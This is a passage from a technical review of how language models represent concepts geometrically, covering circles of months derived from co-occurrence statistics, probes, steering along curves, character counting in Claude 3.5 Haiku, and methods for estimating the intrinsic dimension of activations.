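The first two coordinates have equal amplitude, so they place the months on a circle in calendar order. The remaining coordinates are higher harmonics, waves that go up and down two or more times a year.

How much variance each harmonic carries depends on how quickly C falls as months get further apart. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that exponential decay fits well. Measure time so that the year runs from −1 to 1, and let the excess co-occurrence fall as exp(−Δ/σ) for a gap of Δ, adding up the contributions from both directions round the year and from neighbouring years. With many words around the circle, the amplitude of the nth pair approaches

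aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

The variance is proportional to aₙ². For σ = 1, the first three values of 1/(1 + π²n²) are 0.0920, 0.0247 and 0.0111, and the sum over all n is (coth 1 − 1)/2, or 0.1565. The first pair therefore carries 58.8 per cent of the variance, the second 15.8 and the third 7.1. With exactly twelve words instead of very many, the shares are about 61, 17 and 9 per cent. The same formula gives the shares for other values of σ:

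| σ | Time for the excess to fall by a factor of e | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 months | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 54% | 17% | 8% |
| 1 | 6 months | 59% | 16% | 7% |
| Very large | | 61% | 15% | 7% |

About two fifths of the variance lies outside the plane of the circle, however slowly the co-occurrence falls. The third principal component is a wave in 2θ, which rises and falls twice over the year, so in three dimensions the months trace the rim of a saddle, a shape researchers have named after Pringles crisps. For σ = 1, the participation ratio of the whole loop is about 5.3, although its intrinsic dimension is 1.

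### Open curves for years

Historical years have a beginning and an end, so 1700 and 2020 aren't neighbours and the matrix isn't circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for the exponential curve by treating time as continuous. They look for functions φ on the interval from −1 to 1 that satisfy

∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) φ(y) dy = λφ(x).

Differentiating both sides twice turns this into φ″ = −k²φ, with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). The solutions are again sines and cosines, but the conditions at the two ends allow only certain frequencies k, and at these frequencies the interval no longer contains a whole number of waves. Subtracting the average adds a constant to the cosines.

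For σ = 1, the two lowest frequencies are about 2.03 and 3.29. A frequency of π would give one full wave over the period. The first coordinate, sin(2.03x), rises through most of the period, while the second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an arch. PCA produces arches from almost any smooth sequence, however, so an arch is weak evidence for this explanation.

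For other pairs of components, the theory predicts more distinctive plots called Lissajous curves, the looping figures that an oscilloscope draws from two sine waves. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in the vectors for the years 1700 to 2020. The curves have kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about events in the war years that the interval between two dates no longer determines how often they occur together.

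### Why a linear probe can read a date or a place

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, with weights fitted to known answers. In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that such probes could recover the dates of events and the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. A probe can recover dates from a rippling curve, without a straight axis for time, because the coordinates along the curve are waves of increasing frequency. A weighted sum of these waves can approximate any reasonable function of position, including position itself. This sum is a Fourier series truncated to the available components.

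For very many words around a loop, a probe with the first R pairs of components leaves a fraction

(6/π²) · (1/(R + 1)² + 1/(R + 2)² + …)

of the variance in position unexplained. This is 39 per cent with one pair, 11 with five and 6 with ten. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound for grids of any dimension D, in which the squared error falls as r^(−1/D) for r components. Halving the error for a position on a map therefore takes about four times as many components, compared with twice as many for a date.

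They checked the rate on the word vectors for 1900 to 2020, fitting the probe to a random half of the years and testing it on the rest. The training error fell as predicted. The test error rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training years, as happens in any regression with as many weights as data points. A penalty on large weights removed this peak. A successful probe therefore shows that the order of dates can be recovered, but not that the model represents time along a straight line.

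### How well the predictions hold

The derivation depends on translation symmetry in real text. Karkada and colleagues looked for it in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The matrix block for the months is close to circulant, and the exponential curve fits it well except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. This mismatch matters little because adding a constant to the diagonal shifts every eigenvalue equally.

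In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the test on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The interval between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their entries of M. In the first four components, the months' vectors had an average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of 0.96 with the predicted ones, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. Successive months were typically 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 in the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60.

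The agreement between predicted and actual word vectors is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because both papers compute the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M, and a nearly circulant M necessarily produces a circle. The theory also predicts the wrong overall scale, because the simple derivation assumes there are no negative eigenvalues, while the full matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A more general version allows for negative eigenvalues, and the predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes still hold.

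Larger models are a harder test of the predictions because their activations aren't computed from M. Karkada and colleagues recorded activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, at the end of prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776". The months formed a loop and the years a rippled open curve, much like the predicted shapes. For the 48 contiguous US states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a whole passage into one vector. Because the states don't lie on a regular grid, the researchers computed the predictions numerically, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance. In both models the leading components varied slowly across the map, as predicted.

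These comparisons are mostly visual, and the activations contain information about more than dates and places. In Gemma 2, the leading component for the states separated one-token names from two-token names, and the researchers left it out. The model also processes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations.

Storan and colleagues also tried cases with other symmetries. On a sphere, spherical harmonics take the place of sines and cosines, and the theory predicts that broad variations across the sphere should come before finer ones. They reanalysed the activations of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, for 188 stars and constellations. The components appeared in the predicted order, as they did in four of the other six models. The angle between two objects in the sky explained about half the variation in how similar their activations were.

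The source of this sphere in text was harder to find. The Wikipedia sample showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, probably because most of the names have more common meanings. Four of 24 astronomy books, all stargazing guides, did show this relation, and their word vectors formed a rough sphere. Storan and colleagues chose those four because their co-occurrences matched the sky, so the guides show that some text has statistics that can produce a rough sphere, but not that the models learned the sphere from such text.

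### Removing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, it should vanish without them. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month–month entry of M to zero, as if the months occurred independently of one another. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions for the vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out of this analysis, because the word is also a verb.)

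Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the altered matrix exactly would also reproduce its zeros. With only 1,000 dimensions, the vectors capture the strongest patterns in the whole matrix, including the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Each month's co-occurrences with thousands of such words are enough to locate it in the year.

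A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero, and recovered the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not recover it. Adding more helper words improved the reconstruction, and it improved faster with seasonal words than with random ones. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for their similarity to the month vectors, so these words were expected to carry information about the months, but the experiment shows that ten of them are enough to recover the order.

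Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had similarly found in 2020 that analogies such as "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman" survived the removal of every sentence containing the word pairs. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explained this robustness by underlying yes-or-no attributes, such as gender, that many words share. The account of the months replaces these attributes with a continuous variable, the time of year.

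Suppose each word i has a season tᵢ in which it is most common. At time of year t, its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at 0 and averages to zero over the year. Suppose also that, once t is fixed, words occur independently. Averaging over a year of length T gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)), with K(Δ) = (1/T) ∫ g(u) g(u + Δ) du.

How often two words co-occur then depends only on the time between their seasons. This translation symmetry, which the earlier derivation assumed, now follows from the shared variable.

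The robustness comes from the size of the eigenvalues. Let g be half a cosine, so that each word is 50 per cent more common than average at its peak and 50 per cent less common six months later. K is then one eighth of a cosine, and for N words spread evenly over the year the largest eigenvalue is about N/16. With 1,000 seasonal words it is 62.5. Removing the entries between twelve of them changes the matrix by at most 12/16, or 0.75, in the same units. January's coordinate on the main eigenvector is a sum over 1,000 words, and the deletion affects only 12 terms, so the coordinate moves by about 1 per cent. Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N, and that the effect of deleting a fixed number of entries doesn't grow.

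Words in real vocabularies also differ in gender, number, geography and much else. Karkada and colleagues therefore combined the seasonal variable with a set of yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently of it. In this model, the seasonal and attribute eigenvectors occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the circle remains. This result depends on the attributes being independent of the season. Attributes tied to the season, such as being a winter sport, would not separate as cleanly.

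This is the clearest case so far of correlation producing a curve as well as a flat subspace. The shared variable makes seasonal words correlate, and their vectors fall on a loop because each word has its own place on a single cycle.

### Distance along the curve

Karkada and colleagues derive the positions of words from text. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the concept and ask what its representation would have to look like. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. A feature that is only present or absent has a single value. For dates, the set is a circle of days and the distance is the number of days between two of them.

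Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that nearby values have nearby directions. If so, the directions must together have the same overall form as the values. Dates, which repeat every year, form a closed loop, and a range of years forms an open curve, however much either bends.

The second hypothesis concerns distance. For two values a small distance d apart, it requires the cosine similarity of their directions to be a smooth function g of d², decreasing at zero. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². Each small step in the concept therefore corresponds to a step in activation space that is longer or shorter by a fixed factor. Adding up the steps gives their theorem:

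length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

Straight-line distances between far-apart points can be misleading, since the curve may bend back on itself, but distances along the curve remain faithful.

Modell and colleagues tested this on OpenAI text embeddings of colours and dates, and on GPT-2 small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. They estimated distances along each curve by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. The distances between dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days separating the dates. The fit for hues around the colour wheel was weaker. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent ones were too far apart for a linear scale. The researchers then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation reached 0.99. This is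 only a weak test of the theory, because they chose the logarithmic scale after the linear one had failed.

The stretched scale is also hard to reconcile with Karkada and colleagues' finding that the plain interval between years fits Wikipedia well. The discrepancy could arise because GPT-2 learned from other web pages, or because Modell and colleagues first passed its activations through an SAE.

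The two theories also differ at small distances. If similarity decays exponentially, it peaks sharply at zero and falls in proportion to the time between two words, not to its square. The second hypothesis then fails, and the curve's length grows without limit as more words fill the loop. Keeping only a few harmonics rounds off the peak and makes length along the loop proportional to time again. This may help explain why Modell and colleagues had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances matched. Their own explanation is that similarity in meaning is richer than a simple circle of days or hues can capture, and they often saw clear structure in the components they discarded.

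*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested three language models and found little support for the idea that the points between two words also mean something, which is easy to assume from both accounts. Olah had suggested looking for midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* had reported that the time of day moves a weekday's representation towards its neighbours.

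In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a clock time to a sentence turned the weekday activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it by a similar amount. Moving an activation part of the way to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but an equal shift off the ring changed it by one or two hours. Moving an early-layer activation steadily around the ring changed the model's output little near each day and quickly in between. Across tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

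The smooth curve drawn through the seven weekdays is an interpolation, and Llama doesn't seem to use the stretches between them. This is consistent with Modell and colleagues' framework, in which a feature with seven values should give seven points, and with the co-occurrence theory, which places only words that exist. Calendar dates gave a fuller loop. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 vectors filled it in.

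### Context, hierarchy and the later layers

A word embedding has one vector for "May", whether it means the month or the verb, but a language model can use context to distinguish the two. When the prompt was a single word, the model's activation for "May" stayed off the circle of months through all the layers. When "The month of the year is" preceded the word, the distortion faded from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues offer no theory of this, and a table of pairwise counts can't explain it because both meanings share a single row.

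They also left hierarchy unexplained, but Nava and Wyart (2026) have since extended the approach to it in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They used WordNet, a database that records which nouns are kinds of others, so that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words occur together less often the more steps apart they are in this tree, and the decay is roughly exponential. For a regular tree, the eigenvectors of M then split the words from coarse to fine, separating plants from animals before birds from fish. Leaving out ambiguous words, they found this pattern in word vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. The words form a branching arrangement instead of a smooth curve.

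*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) studies the last layer, where a model turns its final activation into probabilities for the next token. One example is a set of prompts that ask when a project will finish if it starts on Monday, on Tuesday and so on. If the correct probabilities shift by a day each time, then in the paper's simplified model the best final activations have a circulant table of dot products, and so do the best vectors for scoring the seven answers. As before, the circulant tables lead to sines and cosines. The proof treats the final activations as numbers that training can set freely, subject to a limit on their total size, so it doesn't show how the earlier layers produce them.

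No one has yet derived what training does to these shapes between the input and the output. Even where the circle is present, later layers don't necessarily compute with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle when it reads them, but answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers.

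## Curves that come from what the model computes

The circle of months comes from correlations among words that share a season. Networks also form circles and maps when their inputs have no such correlations, because a task can require the network to compute numbers, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, that trace out a shape when plotted together. Prieto and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the kind of feature involved.

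A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property, such as whether the current word is "cat", that a linear classifier can recover from the activation. This definition doesn't require the vectors for "cat" and "dog" to be related in any particular way. When they are, Prieto and colleagues attribute the relation to correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. A value-coding feature is a number, such as an angle or a latitude, that a linear probe can recover. Two value-coding features with the values cos θ and sin θ form a circle regardless of how many spare dimensions the network has.

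### Sums and city maps

Their first experiment used addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A small network learned a vector of 100 numbers for each integer from 0 to 112, joined the vectors of two integers and passed them through three hidden layers. Each pair of integers occurred only once in the data, so no integer appeared more often with some partners than with others. Each position in the pair holds exactly one integer. If all the integers are equally common there, any two of them have the same correlation, −1/112, so the correlations can't be used to order the integers.

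The learned vectors nevertheless contained circles. The reason is a rule from trigonometry. With ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k,

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb.

A network that adds integers modulo 113 can represent each integer n by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πkn/113. It can combine the sines and cosines of two integers to get the angle of their sum, and the angle returns to its starting point at 113, as the remainder does. Any whole number k from 1 to 112 works, so consecutive integers needn't be neighbours on the circle. For k = 5, the neighbours of 0 are 45 and 68.

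In the second experiment, a network learned to name which of eight compass directions leads from one US city to another. The cities were the 1,000 most populous, and again each pair occurred only once. A network can solve this task by comparing the cities' coordinates, and this one learned them. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

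To check that the networks depended on these values, the researchers removed parts of the learned vectors. When they kept only the directions that encoded the values, they discarded over 90 per cent of the dimensions.

| Task | Accuracy of the intact network | Only value-coding directions kept | Value-coding directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

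Uniform random guessing would score 12.5 per cent on the first task and 0.9 per cent on the second, so little ability remained without the value-coding directions.

The two definitions concern what a probe can read, so they don't establish where a shape came from. For example, the date is also a value-coding feature on Karkada and colleagues' curve of years, which correlation produced. These experiments suggest a different cause because the inputs had no useful correlations and accuracy collapsed without the values. However, both networks were small and had a single task.

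### Counting characters in a line

A large language model has to work out a similar hidden quantity when it reads text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code. To predict a line break, it must know whether the next word still fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The likely continuation, " aluminum.", needs ten characters, so the model should break the line.

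The model receives tokens as ID numbers that don't include their lengths, so it has to learn the lengths and add them up. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, although the activations for different counts, like those for different years, don't lie along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance, and in the space they span, the averages followed a twisting one-dimensional curve.

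A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between placing 150 counts on a straight line through the origin and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. Points on such a line all have the same direction and differ only in length, and transformers remove differences in length by repeatedly rescaling their activations to a standard size. Perpendicular directions would use 150 dimensions. Bending the curve more keeps neighbouring counts further apart.

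Suppose the 150 counts are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are then 0.042 apart. Now give half of each vector's squared length to a second circle, in two new dimensions, that turns ten times as fast. The vectors still have length 1, but neighbours are 0.30 apart, about seven times as far. The drawback is that some distant counts become similar. The cosine similarity falls to about zero for counts seven apart, then climbs back to 0.90 for counts fifteen apart. Mixing in more frequencies weakens this rebound.

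Gurnee and colleagues call the rebound ringing and found it in Haiku's vectors for the counts. They reproduced it by starting with an ideal table of similarities, in which each point on a loop resembles its neighbours and is perpendicular to everything else, and keeping only the five best dimensions. The same mathematics produced the months' harmonics. The similarities between months came from word counts, while those between counts come from the need to tell nearby numbers apart, so we can't tell what caused a curve from its ripples.

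The curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a vector called a query from the current activation and a vector called a key from each earlier activation, and gives most weight to the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. In Haiku, the activation at a line break represents the width of the line that has just ended, on a curve much like the one for the current count. Certain "boundary heads" rotate one curve against the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width of i + ε, where ε is a small offset. If each curve were a single circle, the dot product for a width w would be

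query · key = cos(ω(w − i − ε)).

This dot product depends only on the number of characters remaining, w − i, and peaks when that number equals ε, whatever the width. If both counts were represented as positions along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × w, which grows steadily as i increases and has no peak near the end of the line of text.

This requires a single linear map that slides the whole curve along itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a generic curve with many bends has no such map. Curves built from sines and cosines have one, and the curve in Haiku approximately does too.

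One boundary head can't distinguish all the relevant distances, since its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku uses several with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that separates these distances. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning a 91% chance of ranking a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen position without one.

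The researchers also traced how the model builds the first curve. Five attention heads in the first layer each produce outputs that lie along a nearly straight line. The heads cover different ranges of the count, and the sum of their outputs is a curve. Heads in the next layer make the estimate of the count more precise.

Several interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer greatly increased the model's loss at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to code. Inserting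 "@@" into the example drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

### Moving activations along a curve

Replacing one average activation with another tests points on a curve but not the path between them. Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B from one average to another, for example from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, including when it described temperatures or named colours from their numerical codes.

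Comparing the curve with a straight path is a stronger test of whether the curve matters. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. With the standard deviation held at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. They then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they moved activations straight towards those for 700, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following the curve shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

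Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the same comparison with questions like "What is four days after Monday?" They fitted one curve to the average activations in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B and another to the model's ordinary output probabilities. As they moved an activation along the first curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that weren't adjacent. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs from the curved paths were on average 2.8 times closer to the curve of ordinary outputs than outputs from straight paths.

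They also searched for activations that would produce a given sequence of ordinary outputs. For weekdays, these activations matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight path. The match was looser for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. They confined the search to 32 principal components of the activations, which made it somewhat easier.

These results show that later layers respond sensibly to points along the curve, but they would probably look much the same whatever had produced the curve. Training adapts the later layers to the activations that real inputs produce, and the middle of a straight path is far from any of those, so strange outputs are expected there. Steering also can't show that the model reached its answer by moving along the curve, especially in layer 28 of 32, where most of the computation is already done. Outputs can also change in the right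 order without changing steadily, as Gupta and colleagues found for the ring of weekdays.

### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examines an earlier step in the same Llama model, where it combines a month with a number of months. The researchers looked for small subspaces whose contents they could transplant from one prompt to another with a predictable effect on the answer. Until layer 18, they could transplant the starting month or the number of months at the last token of the question. After the feed-forward part of that layer (which processes each position separately), they could transplant the answer there instead, so this part combines the two.

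If the model found the answer by rotating the circle of months, the answer should lie on that circle at this point. Probes couldn't reliably find such a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

At layer 18, the model represents the answer as an ordinary number. Transplanting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. Transplanting from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. If answers with an extra hundred are counted as correct, these transplants gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, and they never produced the name of a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but transplanting from them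 gave different numbers.

The transplants also helped to explain the model's mistakes. On questions Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the transplanted sum was still right 63 per cent of the time. In those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

The model adds using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic, rather than 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a position. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's feed-forward part, compute most of the addition for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86. The researchers could also change answers about months using directions found from plain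 addition alone, although they had to change the activations by much more than normal.

Adding in base 10 is compatible with the steering results, because by layer 28 the model has already converted the sum back into a month or a day. Moving an activation along the circle at that point changes an answer the model has already computed. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* showed that intervening on the circles of days and months changes the model's answers, but a model can read a month from a circle and still add in base 10. The detailed evidence covers only one model and questions that count forwards. How the model converts 14 into "February" remains unexplained.

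### Telling the two causes apart

The circles for numbers show how one shape can have either cause. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for periodic patterns in the vectors that language models learn for the integers from 0 to 999. Every model examined had strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10. So did a list of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because round numbers are common.

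They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer with 300 million parameters, trained on web text, scored 85. When they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the periodic patterns survived but the score fell to chance. Exchanging the numbers between passages, which kept the sequences of numbers but separated them from their surrounding words, gave a score of 29. A periodic pattern only requires the average vectors for different last digits to differ. Reading the digit also requires vectors that share a digit to be close enough together, and the model needed training text that preserved which words and numbers occur together to learn this.

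Training on arithmetic alone also led to this result. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, and the classifier became nearly perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the models no longer needed to compute a remainder, and the classifier's scores stayed near chance. In base 15, the periods changed to 3, 5 and 15.

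The most informative test is therefore to change either the word statistics or the task while keeping the other fixed. If scrambling which words occur together destroys a shape, the shape depended on those statistics. If a shape's period changes with the number base or the modulus, it depends on the task. These tests require retraining, which is rarely practical for a large model, so most evidence has to come from the finished model and its data.

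Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches how features occur together. The circle of months does, but a circle that puts 0 between 45 and 68 would match a calculation and no plausible pattern in text. Finding where the shape first appears also helps. The curve for character counts forms only as attention heads add up token lengths, which suggests that it comes from computation. Deleting a subspace or transplanting its contents can show whether the model uses a shape, but a model can also use a shape that came from its data.

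A language model's task is to predict text, so the two causes often overlap. Haiku needs to count characters only because its training data contains wrapped lines, in which the chance of a line break depends on the count. The statistics can also produce a shape that suits a calculation. When co-occurrence depends only on the time between two months, the months form a circle, and a single rotation moves every month forward by the same amount, much as the boundary heads shift one count against another. Training could build on this circle instead of creating a new one, though Llama-3.1-8B apparently doesn't use it to add months.

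## Measuring the dimension and shape of activations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a concept, such as the months, and looked at how a model represents it. Without a chosen concept, they have only a table of raw activations, with perhaps 10,000 rows, one per text, and 4,096 columns. Several standard measurements estimate how many dimensions the rows occupy and whether they form loops or separate pieces. If each text also has a label, such as a date, researchers can compare the activations with a particular shape. Any of these methods can indicate a simple structure for reasons unrelated to correlated features, so a large part of the work is running controls to rule those reasons out.

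### The covariance spectrum

The spectrum of the covariance matrix is the list of its eigenvalues from largest to smallest. If the activations lie near a flat ten-dimensional subspace, the spectrum drops sharply after the tenth eigenvalue.

The spectrum overstates the dimension of a curved set, as it did for the loop of months. A loop built from ten harmonics of equal amplitude has 20 equal eigenvalues but an intrinsic dimension of 1. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a neuroscience review, treats intrinsic and embedding dimension as separate properties of a recording and argues that both are worth measuring.

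A few coordinates with huge values can make activations look lower-dimensional than they are. Many language models produce these "massive activations" at certain positions, often the first token of a text, and they make other positions attend to that token almost regardless of the text. In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that the first principal component held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. In GPT-2 it held 97 per cent, which limits the participation ratio to at most 1/0.97², or about 1.06, so the layer looks almost one-dimensional.

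In some models, leaving out the first position stops the first component from dominating. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced that component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent. For models like Qwen, one can subtract the first component from every activation and analyse what remains.

### Distances to the nearest neighbours

A small enough piece of a curved set is nearly flat, so curvature has little effect on an estimator that uses only short distances. The best-known one, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest neighbour, r₂.

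Suppose the points near a given point are spread evenly over a d-dimensional set. The volume of a ball of radius r is then proportional to rᵈ. If the second neighbour is at distance r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so the chance that it lies within a distance s is (s/r₂)ᵈ. For any m of at least 1, it follows that

P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m⁻ᵈ.

The density of the points has dropped out. Taking logarithms gives P(ln(r₂/r₁) > t) = e⁻ᵈᵗ, which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Setting the average over N points equal to 1/d gives the estimate

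d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

If the average log ratio is 0.1, the dimension is 10, and the second neighbour is typically about 10 per cent farther away than the first. On a line, the average log ratio is 1, and the second neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the first.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced the method in a slightly different form, which fits a straight line to the distribution of the ratios. For 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated a dimension of 2.01, whereas PCA would count three directions. The method was less accurate on a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, where the estimate was 6.05, but this rose to 22.16 when they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios.

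Noise can dominate the shortest distances between points and raise the estimated dimension. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 other directions. With all the points, neighbours were so close together that the noise added to the distances between them, and the estimate rose above 2. With random subsets of about 1,000 points, neighbours were farther apart and the estimate settled at 2. They therefore recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a plateau.

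Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues explain in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2026) that the curvature of the set can inflate the dimension estimate in large neighbourhoods, just as noise does in small ones. Their method enlarges the neighbourhood of each point until the density inside it no longer looks constant. Checking the density requires knowing the dimension, so the method starts from the TwoNN estimate, then alternates between choosing neighbourhoods and re-estimating the dimension until the estimate stops changing.

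When the true dimension is high, points in a sample of any practical size have no close neighbours. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is expected to be about 10,000^(−1/d) away from it. This distance is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.63 in twenty and 0.91 in a hundred, where the nearest point is almost as far away as the ball's edge. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found in simulations that TwoNN and a related estimator underestimated the true dimension by more as it increased.

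A single estimate can also mislead when the data combine pieces of different dimension. Suppose half the points lie on a line and half fill a ten-dimensional region. The average log ratio is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so TwoNN returns 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8, which is not the dimension of either piece.

### Words as clusters

Language models complicate the choice of scale because their activations form clusters. Activations for the same word in different contexts usually lie closer together than activations for different words. Depending on the scale, an estimator can therefore measure either the variation within one word's cluster or the arrangement of the clusters.

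The estimated dimension of a word class can depend on how many different words are sampled and how often each appears. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took samples of 10,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, each at the last word of a Wikipedia passage. They estimated dimension with a relative of TwoNN that compares the distance to the kth nearest neighbour with the distance to the (k/2)th. With k = 128, nouns had a much higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. This difference isn't good evidence that nouns have richer meanings, because prepositions had the higher dimension when both classes were limited to 25 words with 400 passages each.

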